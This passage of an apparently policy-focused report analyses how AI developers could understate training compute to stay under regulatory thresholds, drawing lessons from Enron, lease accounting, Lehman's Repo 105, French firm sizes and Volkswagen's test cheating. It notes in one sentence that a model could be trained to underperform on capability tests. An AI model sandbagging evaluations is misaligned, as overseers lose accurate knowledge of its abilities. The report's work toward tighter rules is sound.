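The developer would then be over the threshold, whereas now it could report 1.0. Averaging also reduces the benefit of understating one estimate, since cutting it by 20 per cent lowers the geometric mean by only about 11 per cent. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.17 here. The harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric mean and falls further below it as the estimates diverge, so a regulator would have to specify which mean to use.

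Averaging two estimates doesn't show which is right. With estimates of 0.8 and 1.12, the geometric mean is 0.95, even if the true total is 1.12. Comparing the estimates may be more useful, because chip-hours include everything the developer ran on those chips. A hardware estimate far above the parameter estimate could reveal work that the developer left out.

That check works only if the developer measures utilisation independently. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, compares the tokens a cluster processes per second with the most it could process at peak speed. To calculate it, a developer uses the same 6 operations per parameter for each token as in the parameter-based formula. Putting this into the hardware-based formula gives:

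chips × time × peak speed × (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak speed) = 6 × parameters × tokens

The chips and their speed cancel out, so if the developer averages utilisation over all the chip-hours, the two methods must agree, and an auditor learns nothing from the agreement. A real cross-check would need data such as the chips' activity logs or the cluster's electricity use.

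The simple parameter-based formula can also be too low when a model trains on long texts. As a model reads each token, it compares it with earlier tokens in the text, and the formula leaves out these comparisons. For Llama 3 405B, according to Erben and colleagues, including them raises the total from 3.8 to 4.06 × 10^25. The increase is small because only about 5 per cent of the training used very long texts, of about 131,000 tokens. The extra compute is approximately:

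extra share ≈ text length ÷ (12 × width)

Width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token, is 16,384 for this model. At 131,000 tokens, the extra share is about two-thirds. A developer that trained such a model entirely on texts of that length and used the simple formula would report 60 per cent of the real total, an error well outside the Commission's margin.

The European Commission tries to prevent this by limiting the simple formula to "large" models, but its definition of "large" seems to contain a mistake. A footnote compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's number of parameters. For a text of 131,000 tokens, a model would need significantly more than 11,000 parameters to count as large, and every modern language model has millions or billions. The scaling-law paper that the Commission cites uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters,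 and correcting the footnote to match would close the gap.

### Leaving out small items

Erben and colleagues based their 20 per cent allowance for small items on the estimation error that remains after averaging. But estimation errors can raise or lower the total, while leaving out work always lowers it, so a regulator that tolerates a 20 per cent error doesn't have to accept a 20 per cent omission.

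The table shows how large the true total could be when the developer reports 1.0 × 10^25. The 5 per cent figure for safety work is hypothetical.

| What the developer uses | Largest true total |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent allowance only | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 30 per cent margin only | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Margin and allowance | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Margin, allowance and a 5 per cent safety exemption | 1.7 × 10^25 |

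With both the allowance and the margin, a developer that used 1.625 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out a fifth, bringing the total down to 1.3 × 10^25, and then use the margin to report 1.0 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines currently include only the 30 per cent margin. The Commission calls it an "overall" margin, which suggests that it should cover every source of error, including small omissions. A regulator that adopted the allowance could keep to that principle by counting the allowance as part of the 30 per cent.

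### Number formats and operations

Even the basic unit causes confusion. Mayer Brown's 2025 summary of the European guidelines defined FLOP as a speed, in operations per second, rather than as a number of operations.

Developers can store the numbers in a model in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the bits makes the numbers less precise but typically doubles a chip's speed. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations in 32-bit and 16-bit formats perform almost equally well. If a law counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could therefore halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, with little loss of performance. The European Commission prevents this by counting all operations equally, whatever their precision.

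A developer can still get the wrong total by mixing figures for different number formats. Suppose it trains in 8-bit format and its chips reach 35 per cent of their 8-bit peak speed. If it multiplies that 35 per cent by the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, it will report half the real total. This is a false calculation, not a lawful reading of the rules, and an auditor can find it by checking that both figures refer to the same format.

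The same applies to chips that skip zeros. Some Nvidia chips can run about twice as fast if half the parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero, and Nvidia often quotes that higher speed. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations the chip performs. The principle also applies to mixture-of-experts models. Using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the formula, instead of only the active ones, would raise its total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25.

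Utilisation leaves more room for judgement. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent, and the European Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples. A developer whose chips achieved 50 per cent could assume 35 per cent and report 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^25. Requiring developers to use measured utilisation for completed runs would remove that choice.

BitNet, an experimental type of language model, could have a bigger effect because it replaces most multiplications with additions of very simple numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could lower the 6 in the parameter-based formula to as little as 0.16. The total for a model of Llama 3 405B's size, trained on as much text, would then be only 1 × 10^24 FLOP.

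However, they got 0.16 by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy saving, a factor of about 38. An addition that uses very little energy is still one operation. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would cut the number of operations by about half, not by a factor of 38. A regulator should require a count of operations that includes integer arithmetic, as California does. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained mainly with integers might argue that most of its work didn't count.

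### Mixed chips and prices

For a cluster with more than one type of chip, the European Commission tells developers to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, and multiply by average utilisation. This can give the wrong total if the faster chips are also busier.

Developers that train on more than one type of chip should calculate the compute for each type separately and add the results, because using averages can undercount the total. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 H100s at 45 per cent utilisation and 3,000 older A100s at 25 per cent. Their peak speeds are 989 and 312 trillion operations a second. Calculating each group separately gives a total of about 679,000 trillion operations a second. Across all 4,000 chips, the average peak speed is 481 trillion and the average utilisation is 30 per cent. Multiplying those averages by the number of chips gives about 578,000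 trillion, or 15 per cent less.

Cost measures have a similar problem, because the total depends on how the chips are priced. A company that buys chips at $30,000 each and spreads the purchase over five years of constant use pays about 68 cents an hour per chip, plus perhaps 10 cents for electricity. A run that costs $100 million at a market rent of $2 per chip-hour would cost about $39 million on the company's books. If the company spread the purchase over three years instead, the run would cost about $62 million. These figures omit buildings, networking and staff, but they show how much a company could lower a cost total through ordinary accounting choices.

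California's vetoed SB 1047 used market prices, but let the developer assess them. A regulator could instead publish one hourly price for each type of chip and require everyone to use it. Two companies that did the same work on the same chips would then have the same total, though it wouldn't be what each company paid.

### Powers of ten and ratios

A factor of 1.3 or 1.6 matters for models just above a threshold, but it is too small to make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP look like one trained with 10^25. If models between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 11 per cent of them could get below the 10^25 threshold with the 30 per cent margin alone, and about 21 per cent could with the 20 per cent allowance as well. If there were 30 models in that range, that would be about three and six models.

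The effect is also small compared with technical progress. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a factor of 1.3 equals a little over two months of progress, and a factor of 1.6 equals about four months. Leaving a teacher model out of the count can have a much larger effect, so regulators should probably deal with that first.

Small errors matter more when a rule depends on a ratio. Under the European one-third rule, a company that modifies a model compares its own compute with the original developer's. If it has to estimate both, the 30 per cent margin lets it report too little for its own work and too much for the original. The largest true share it could report as one-third is:

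(1/3) × 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.62

The company could therefore use 62 per cent as much compute as the original developer and still not count as the provider of the changed model. If the original developer disclosed an exact total, the limit would be 43 per cent.

Limits on the share of computing power a company uses for research, like the one in SB 27, raise the same problem with mixed chips. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and make companies publish the conversion ratios. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 A100s to serve customers. Research then uses 50 per cent of its computing power by number of chips, 76 per cent by peak speed, and 62 per cent by how fast the chips can read from memory. All three figures are accurate, and SB 27 would let the company choose its own unit, so it could meet a 60 per cent limit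 by counting chips, without changing how it uses them.

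## Lessons from financial reporting

Companies were designing around numerical tests long before anyone counted FLOP. A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes, and lenders use it to judge how much the company can safely borrow. A company that wants to look safer can repay some of its debt, or it can arrange the debt so that accounting rules let it leave it off the balance sheet, even though it still has to pay.

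American accountants used to settle many of these cases with percentage thresholds. Three failed badly enough that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets the country's accounting standards, has dropped them or made them much less important.

### Enron and the 3 per cent test

Enron, an energy company, did much of its business through special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task such as holding one investment. Enron had to consolidate any entity that accounting rules treated as part of the company, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. It could leave out the debts of an independent entity.

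*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) sets out the two conditions for independence. An outside owner had to control the entity, and that owner had to invest equity worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets and keep it at risk throughout the deal. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything.

An entity with $100 million of assets could take only $3 million from an outsider and borrow the other $97 million with Enron's guarantee. Enron would bear almost any serious loss but would not report the $97 million as its own debt. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, had described 3 per cent as a minimum and said the right amount depended on the entity, but Enron aimed for almost exactly 3 per cent.

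In 1997, Enron wanted to buy a Californian pension fund out of JEDI, an investment partnership that the two controlled jointly. Without a new outside partner, Enron would have had to add JEDI's debts to its own. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, to set up an entity called Chewco, which bought the pension fund's stake for $383 million. The money came from four places:

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount |
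|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| "Equity" that Barclays had lent to Chewco's owners | $11.4 million |
| Kopper's own investment | $0.1 million |

The last two rows add up to $11.5 million, or 3 per cent of the total. Enron had found no outside investor, so Barclays lent the money under documents that called the loans "certificates" and the interest "yield". Barclays could then treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual at the time.

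But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI supplied it. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3 per cent. Chewco therefore failed the test even formally, yet Enron kept it off the balance sheet for more than three years. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later said it had not known about the cash. Powers and his colleagues, Enron directors who could not compel testimony, never learned whether the shortfall was a mistake, because Kopper declined to explain the arrangement.

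Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001. Adding Chewco and JEDI raised its reported debt by $711 million for 1997 and by $561 million to $685 million for each of the next three years. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the correction.

Enron's Raptor entities are a better example of following a rule in form only. A partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, put in the outside equity. The Raptors promised to cover Enron's losses on a group of investments, which let Enron record gains that offset the losses. But Enron had funded the Raptors mainly with its own shares, so they could not pay if the investments and the share price fell together, as they soon did. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron had never really passed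 on the risk.

FASB replaced the 3 per cent test in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), which it revised that December. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants now had to ask whether an entity had enough equity at risk to finance its activities without further support, and whether its equity investors had the normal powers and risks of owners. If it failed either test, the company that, in the words of CFO magazine, stood to gain or lose the most had to consolidate it. Enron and JEDI backed 97 per cent of Chewco's funding, so Chewco would have had little chance of passing.

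The new test also had a weakness, because a company had to consolidate an entity only if it bore a majority of the entity's expected losses or gains. Suppose an entity has a 90 per cent chance of losing $5 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 million. Its average loss is $7.5 million. If an outsider agrees to cover the first $5 million, it bears two-thirds of that average, and the company behind the entity bears only one-third. But if the entity loses $30 million, the company bears $25 million and the outsider only $5 million.

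Accountants also found the test hard to use. A 2006 presentation published by the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, said the people applying FIN 46 were unfamiliar with its key terms. In June 2009, FASB deleted the majority calculation, according to the accounting guide *Variable Interest Entities (VIE)*. Accountants now look for the company that has power over the entity's most important activities and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains.

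Chewco resembles a nominally independent company that finishes training another developer's model, because in both cases the correct total depends on whether the company is actually independent. But investigators could trace a $6.6 million bank transfer to Barclays, whereas a developer can hand over a model's parameters without paying or invoicing anyone.

### Leases and the 90 per cent test

An airline that borrows money to buy an aircraft has to report the debt. Renting the same aircraft for most of its working life gives the airline much the same use of it for similar payments. A 1976 FASB standard required the airline to treat the lease as a purchase financed by debt if the lease lasted at least 75 per cent of the aircraft's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of its price. Two other tests covered leases that transferred ownership or let the airline buy the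 aircraft later at a bargain price. If a lease met none of the four tests, the airline mentioned the future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

To apply the 90 per cent test, accountants convert future rent into its value today:

present value = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Take an aircraft that costs $100 million and lasts 25 years. An 18-year lease covers 72 per cent of its life, so it stays under the 75 per cent test. At a yearly rent of $8.30 million and an interest rate of 6 per cent, the payments are worth:

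8.30 × 10.83 ≈ $89.9 million

The airline has committed to pay about $149 million in rent over 18 years but reports no debt. If the rent were $20,000 a year higher, its present value would be $90.1 million, and the airline would report that whole amount on its balance sheet.

Companies also had some discretion over the interest rate. A rent of $8.6 million has a present value of $93.1 million at 6 per cent, but only $89.7 million at 6.5 per cent. An airline that could justify the higher rate would stay under the threshold without changing the lease.

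In 2005, SEC staff reported to Congress that leases clustered just short of the tests. According to CFO magazine, the staff wrote that structuring had turned leasing into "an industry unto itself". They examined the accounts of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random, and estimated from this sample that American companies had promised about $1.25 trillion in future lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets.

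The clustering is good evidence that companies designed leases around the tests. The $1.25 trillion estimate is weaker evidence because it includes ordinary leases that would fall under the line without being designed to, such as a shop's five-year rental of a building that will stand for fifty. It also adds up future payments without converting them to present value, so it overstates the debt that companies would have reported.

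The problem lasted until 2019, when listed companies began to apply two new standards, IFRS 16 internationally and ASC 842 in the United States. The standard setters chose to bring nearly all leases onto the balance sheet rather than change the percentages. The airline now reports a liability of about $90 million whether its rent is $8.30 million or $8.32 million, so it gains nothing by cutting the last $20,000.

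ASC 842 still divides leases into two types, which spread the expense differently over the years. Companies may still use 75 and 90 per cent as guides when sorting them, but the percentages matter much less now because both types go on the balance sheet.

Companies can still reduce the liability in other ways, but they usually have to give something up. They can leave out leases of 12 months or less, and they generally exclude rent that depends on sales. A retailer could replace a fixed rent with a share of its takings. That would lower its reported liability but also its real risk, since it would owe less in a bad year. A series of one-year leases would also lower the reported liability, but the landlord could refuse to renew.

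The 90 per cent test for leases worked much like the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since a tiny reduction could remove the whole obligation. Companies had some choice over the interest rate, as developers do when they estimate utilisation. But lease payments are easier to verify than training compute, because both parties hold a signed contract that states the payments and auditors have decades of settled practice in checking them.

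### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands over bonds, receives cash, and promises to buy the bonds back a few days later for slightly more. This is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, though legally it can look like two sales. Banks normally report it as a loan, so the bonds stay on the balance sheet and the debt appears there too.

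Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, found a way to report some of these loans as sales. *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas*, by the lawyer the court appointed to examine the collapse, describes how the method worked.

Under FASB's standard at the time, a bank could report a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the bonds. It kept control if the cash it received covered "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. Under the standard's guideline, cash worth 98 per cent of the bonds was typically enough, and arrangements outside the guideline typically did not meet the test.

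In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over about $102 of bonds for each $100 of cash. In what it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105. The $100 would then buy only about 95 per cent of the replacement bonds, so Lehman concluded that it had given up control of the bonds. The lenders had not usually asked for the extra bonds, but Lehman offered them to get the accounting treatment, even though the deals cost more than ordinary repos with much the same lenders.

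Lehman also needed a legal opinion that the deals were true sales. It couldn't get one under American law, but Linklaters, a London law firm, provided one under English law. Lehman's American businesses therefore moved their bonds to its London company, which carried out the deals.

Valukas used a simplified balance sheet to show the effect of borrowing $50 billion. Net leverage here is total assets minus the $350 billion of loans secured by collateral, divided by the $27 billion of equity.

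| Stage | Total assets | Liabilities | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before borrowing | $800 billion | $773 billion | 16.7 |
| After an ordinary repo | $850 billion | $823 billion | 18.5 |
| After Repo 105 instead | $800 billion | $773 billion | 16.7 |
| After using the Repo 105 cash to repay other debts | $750 billion | $723 billion | 14.8 |

Lehman used Repo 105 to lower its reported leverage in two steps. It first swapped bonds for cash without recording its obligation to pay the cash back, which left its total assets and leverage unchanged. It then lowered its leverage by using the cash to repay debts that it had recorded. Seven to ten days after the deal began, usually early in the next quarter, Lehman borrowed again, bought back the bonds and returned to its former size.

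Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001, usually for $20 billion to $25 billion at a time. In 2007, investors began to worry about how much investment banks had borrowed, and Lehman roughly doubled its use at the end of each quarter:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
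| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually enough to matter. Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9. Lehman's staff were frank about the purpose. Near the end of one quarter, a manager who needed to shed another $2 billion wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

In April 2011, FASB removed the collateral test. Under FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011), a bank has borrowed money if it must buy back essentially the same bonds at a fixed price before they mature, no matter how many extra bonds it hands over. International standards had never required the test.

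The amendment closed the gap that Lehman had used, but it still allowed banks to report a repo as a sale if it lasted until the bonds matured. MF Global, a brokerage, had used such repos to hold European government bonds, and it collapsed six months after the amendment. In October 2012, FASB decided to further restrict which repos could be reported as sales, according to GlobalCapital's *The Fed to FASB, ‘Thanks for Supporting QE3’*. By the end of 2015, investment funds were preparing disclosures that listed repos to maturity among secured loans, according to EisnerAmper's *New ASU 2014-11 Disclosures for Year End 2015* (2016).

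Neither change stops a bank from actually repaying debt for the last few days of a quarter and then borrowing again. A regulator could make that much less useful by requiring banks to report their average debt over the quarter.

A developer that had to report the share of its chips used for research could copy Lehman's timing by switching chips to serving customers on the day of the count. It couldn't lower a model's reported training compute this way, because that total is cumulative.

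### Precise rules and broad principles

Accountants have long argued about whether standards should be precise rules or broad principles. A company can check its position against a precise rule before it signs a contract, two auditors should reach the same answer, and a regulator can prove a breach with arithmetic. Staying just under a threshold gains a company less under a broad principle, such as a duty to report a deal's actual economic effect, but the company may not know until later whether an auditor or a court will agree with its judgement.

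The evidence against precise rules is strong. Enron aimed for the 3 per cent threshold, and companies wrote leases to fall just under the cut-offs. In 2005, SEC staff recommended "objectives-oriented" standards, which state what they are meant to achieve and depend less on exact cut-offs. They also complained that many companies were satisfied with technical compliance, which left regulators and standard setters to drive every improvement.

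Lehman's case complicates this argument, because the test it designed around relied on judgement. FASB had asked accountants to decide what "substantially all" meant and had given 98 per cent only as an example. Lehman treated the example as a fixed threshold and wrote 105 per cent into its own accounting manual. Something similar happened to the SEC staff's 3 per cent, which began as a minimum. A principle with a number attached can therefore become a precise rule in practice, and this could also happen to the European Commission's "indicative" one-third test for modified models.

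The Enron inquiry is good evidence for precise rules. Chewco had to pass both the 3 per cent test and a broad test of control. Powers and colleagues showed that Chewco failed the 3 per cent test by at least $6.6 million, but they could not reach a firm answer on control, even though their lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages of documents. Kopper managed Chewco and worked for Enron, but the partnership agreement put some limits on his powers, and he may have been too junior for his decisions to count as Enron's. If control had been the only test, Enron could have defended its accounts for longer.

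Broad principles also depend on the people who apply them. Arthur Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees, so it was judging deals it had helped design. Ernst & Young knew about Lehman's Repo 105 policy and was comfortable with it. It is harder for an auditor to tell a paying client that its judgement is wrong under a broad principle than that a number is too low under a precise rule.

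Companies sometimes complain about vague rules too. When FASB proposed dropping the collateral test, some investment funds objected that they would now have to judge whether the securities they got back were "substantially the same" as those they had handed over. They expected funds to reach different answers for similar deals. FASB replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. That guidance lists six features to compare, including the borrower, the maturity and the interest rate, so even this principle came with fairly precise instructions.

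The strongest evidence for a broad principle comes from Lehman's duty not to mislead investors, which a company could break even if it followed the collateral rule. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the technical standard, because his main conclusion did not depend on it. Lehman had told investors that it treated all its repos as loans and had not mentioned tens of billions of dollars that it would soon have to repay. Valukas found enough evidence to support claims against four senior executives for misleading reports, and against Ernst & Young for negligence.

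But the broad duty worked slowly. Valukas reported in March 2010, about 18 months after the bankruptcy, too late to help the people who had relied on Lehman's accounts. They would have had an earlier warning if a precise rule had required Lehman to disclose every repo it reported as a sale.

The case for combining a precise threshold with a broad duty is therefore stronger than the case for either alone. Most companies can tell from a precise number whether a rule covers them, and a broad duty lets regulators reach the few that design around the number. The EU AI Act already combines the two for models, because the Commission can consider more than the compute count. A similar duty for the compute total itself would require developers to disclose any large piece of work they had left out, even if the definition allowed the omission. Developers would keep the certainty of a fixed threshold,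 and the regulator would see the excluded work before deciding whether to change the definition.

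## Lessons from emissions tests, carbon accounts and size limits

A company's reported debt depends partly on how accountants read its contracts. Companies and individuals have also found ways to shrink the totals for things that look easier to count, such as employees, exhaust fumes and cash deposits. Economists have studied employee counts closely in France, where many labour duties used to begin when a firm reached 50 employees.

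### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council (elected staff representatives) with its own budget, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) looked for the effect of these duties in tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

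The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases, forming a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line broke at 50 employees. There were more firms than expected just under 50 and fewer between 50 and about 58, and beyond that the line resumed at a lower level. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while 4 per cent of firms with 47 stayed at 47.

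Garicano and colleagues used the break to estimate what the duties cost. For firms over the threshold, the duties worked like a 2.3 per cent tax on wages, partly offset by a fixed saving of 0.94 of one worker's yearly wage. At 50 employees the net cost was therefore:

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21 of a yearly wage

The cost rose with each additional employee. Because French wages are slow to fall, some workers would lose their jobs rather than take lower pay, and the estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP.

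But the firms had reported their own headcounts. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated the same figure from the payroll records that employers send to the social security system, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared. Many firms that reported that number had more.

Careless counting doesn't explain this. At every size, only 10 to 20 per cent of firms reported the right number, but the share that reported too few rose from about 50 to 70 per cent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 exactly two, and so on. The pattern was still visible in firms more than 20 employees above the threshold. A firm with 70 employees that reports 49 has left out 30 per cent of its staff.

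Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether firms really did cluster at 49 employees and errors in the payroll data had hidden it. Such errors would have moved some of these firms up to 50 and others down to 48, so there should have been a spike in firms that had 48 employees in the payroll data but reported 49. There was no such spike.

Firms risked little by under-reporting their headcount on the tax form, because it usually had no effect on their tax and tax inspectors had no reason to check it. Labour inspectors used a different definition of size, which outsiders could not calculate, so the tax figure was often the only one that unions and employees could look up. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the reported headcount reached 50, but barely changed when the full-time-equivalent headcount, which was supposed to trigger the duty to have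 one, reached 50.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the same research, adds that firms that under-reported went on to grow about as fast as similar firms that didn't. This makes it less likely that the threshold held them back. The finding weakens the 3.4 per cent estimate but doesn't disprove it, because Garicano and colleagues also found a break, though a fainter one, in payroll data, and most of their estimated cost comes from there being fewer firms at all larger sizes.

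The French case supports checking a declared total against a record kept for another purpose. Employers risk heavy fines for leaving workers out of the payroll records, which also determine those workers' pensions. For training compute, a cloud company's bills could serve as that record. The statistical method of looking for a cluster just below the threshold is harder to copy. France has enough firms for a spike at 49 employees to stand out, but if only 30 models are near a compute threshold, three of them just below it could be a coincidence.

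### American companies and the $75 million threshold

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(b) requires a listed company to pay an outside auditor to assess its internal controls, which are its checks against errors and fraud in its accounts. The SEC at first postponed this requirement for companies with a "public float" below $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers and other insiders.

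Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, counted the companies in each $1 million band of reported float from 1993 to 2015. Dharmapala then fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold to estimate how many companies would be near it if the rule had no effect. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 higher, or 13 per cent. There was no detectable excess before 2003 and almost none after 2009.

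A small excess of companies just below a size limit can mean that the duty is cheap to meet, but Dharmapala points out that it can also mean that companies find it expensive to change their float. Similarly, if no AI developer reports a total just below 10^25 FLOP, complying may be easy, or shrinking the count may be hard. A developer that leaves out a whole teacher model may also report a total so far below the threshold that nobody checks it.

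*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found a much larger response. It estimated that some companies below the $75 million threshold would otherwise have had floats of up to $95 million, which means they had cut their floats by about a fifth. Dharmapala's estimate of the largest cut was only $1.2 million. Ewens and colleagues looked only at companies that had been below the threshold the year before, and only at 2003 to 2007, when the effect was strongest. Their method also captures companies that overshot and landed well below $75 million. Both studies are good evidence that companies responded, but the size of the response remains very uncertain.

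Some of the responses changed the company itself. Ewens and colleagues found that companies just below the threshold paid out more to shareholders and borrowed more to replace the money. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when SEC rules require them to measure their float, but no more likely to do so in the third.

Other companies reclassified their shareholders. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Gao, 2016) found that companies expecting higher audit costs tended to count more shares as belonging to insiders. Dharmapala notes that companies usually treat anyone with at least 10 per cent of the shares as an insider but sometimes use 5 per cent. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, its managers own 20 per cent and an investment fund owns 7 per cent. With a 10 per cent cut-off, the fund is an outsider and the float is $80 million. With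 a 5 per cent cut-off, the fund is an insider and the float is $73 million, so the company needs no audit of its controls even though nobody has bought or sold a share.

In May 2026, the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) proposed measuring float using the average share price over ten trading days instead of the price on a single day. A company would also have to exceed the threshold two years in a row before its status changed. Averaging would make it less useful for a company to time bad news to lower its float. The two-year rule would protect a company whose shares rise briefly, but it would also let a company escape by dipping below the threshold every other year. France adopted a longer version in 2019, making some duties depend on exceeding a size limit for five years in a row.

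The proposal would also raise the audit threshold to $2 billion, leaving only 19 per cent of listed companies subject to the audit. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that changes to definitions would exempt about 81 per cent of companies from large parts of the rules. Raising the threshold that far would remove the reason for companies to bunch at $75 million, but it would also remove most of the audits.

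For AI, averaging would help with a yearly spending test or a limit on research computing, but not with a model's training compute, which is cumulative. Gao's finding is more relevant to training compute, because a developer that chooses what counts as safety work or failed experiments has much the same freedom as a company that chooses who counts as an insider. However, investors can roughly check a company's float by looking up its share price and largest shareholders, while they have no way to look up a developer's experiments.

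### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Regulators traditionally measured a new car's pollution in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the sequence from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the diesel engine's pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

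Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

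Volkswagen broke the law, but carmakers could also improve their results on the European test lawfully, such as by pumping up the tyres or taping over gaps in the bodywork. A regulator that looked only for illegal software would have missed these methods. By 2015, new cars in Europe emitted about 40 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, up from about 10 per cent in 2001.

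Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have also had to pass a test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads. Portable equipment is less precise than a laboratory, so the EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80. From 2020 the EU reduced the allowance for new models to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. Regulators could likewise reduce the 30 per cent margin for compute estimates as measurement improves.

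Volkswagen's case shows the danger of relying on a test that the subject can recognise. The lesson applies directly to tests of an AI model's capabilities, since a developer can train a model to do badly on them. It applies less well to counting compute. Researchers could borrow or rent a finished car and measure its emissions without Volkswagen's help, but an outsider cannot examine a finished AI model and measure how much computation went into it, so the evidence has to come from records kept during training.

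### Cars that count as trucks

For the 2001 model year, American rules required each manufacturer's passenger cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser to count as a light truck. It looked like a small, old-fashioned car, but it qualified because it had removable rear seats and a flat load floor.

That helped Chrysler twice, because a vehicle that does 25 miles per gallon lowers a manufacturer's average for cars but raises its average for trucks. It uses 4.0 gallons per 100 miles, 0.83 less than the truck standard allows. A truck that does 18 miles per gallon uses about 0.73 more than the standard allows. Each small vehicle moved into the truck class therefore let the manufacturer sell slightly more than one additional truck of that kind.

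Regulators later tightened the definition, and from the 2011 model year many two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles counted as cars.

Ford exploited the same boundary in customs law, where the tariff is 2.5 per cent for passenger vehicles and 25 per cent for cargo vans. It imported delivery vans from Turkey with cheap rear seats, paid the lower rate, then removed the seats before selling the vans. Yew and colleagues attribute a manoeuvre like this to Chrysler, but the court case was Ford's. One court accepted the practice as legitimate planning, but in 2019 an appeals court ruled that the vans were for cargo, based on their design and intended use. Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million.

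A classification is harder to game if it depends on how people will use a product rather than on a feature the maker can easily add or remove. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a developer shouldn't be able to turn a general-purpose model into a specialised one just by rewriting its description. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because carmakers also built more light trucks to meet demand. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new American vehicles in the mid-1970s to well over half by the early 2020s, partly because of cheap petrol and changing tastes.

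### Carbon accounts

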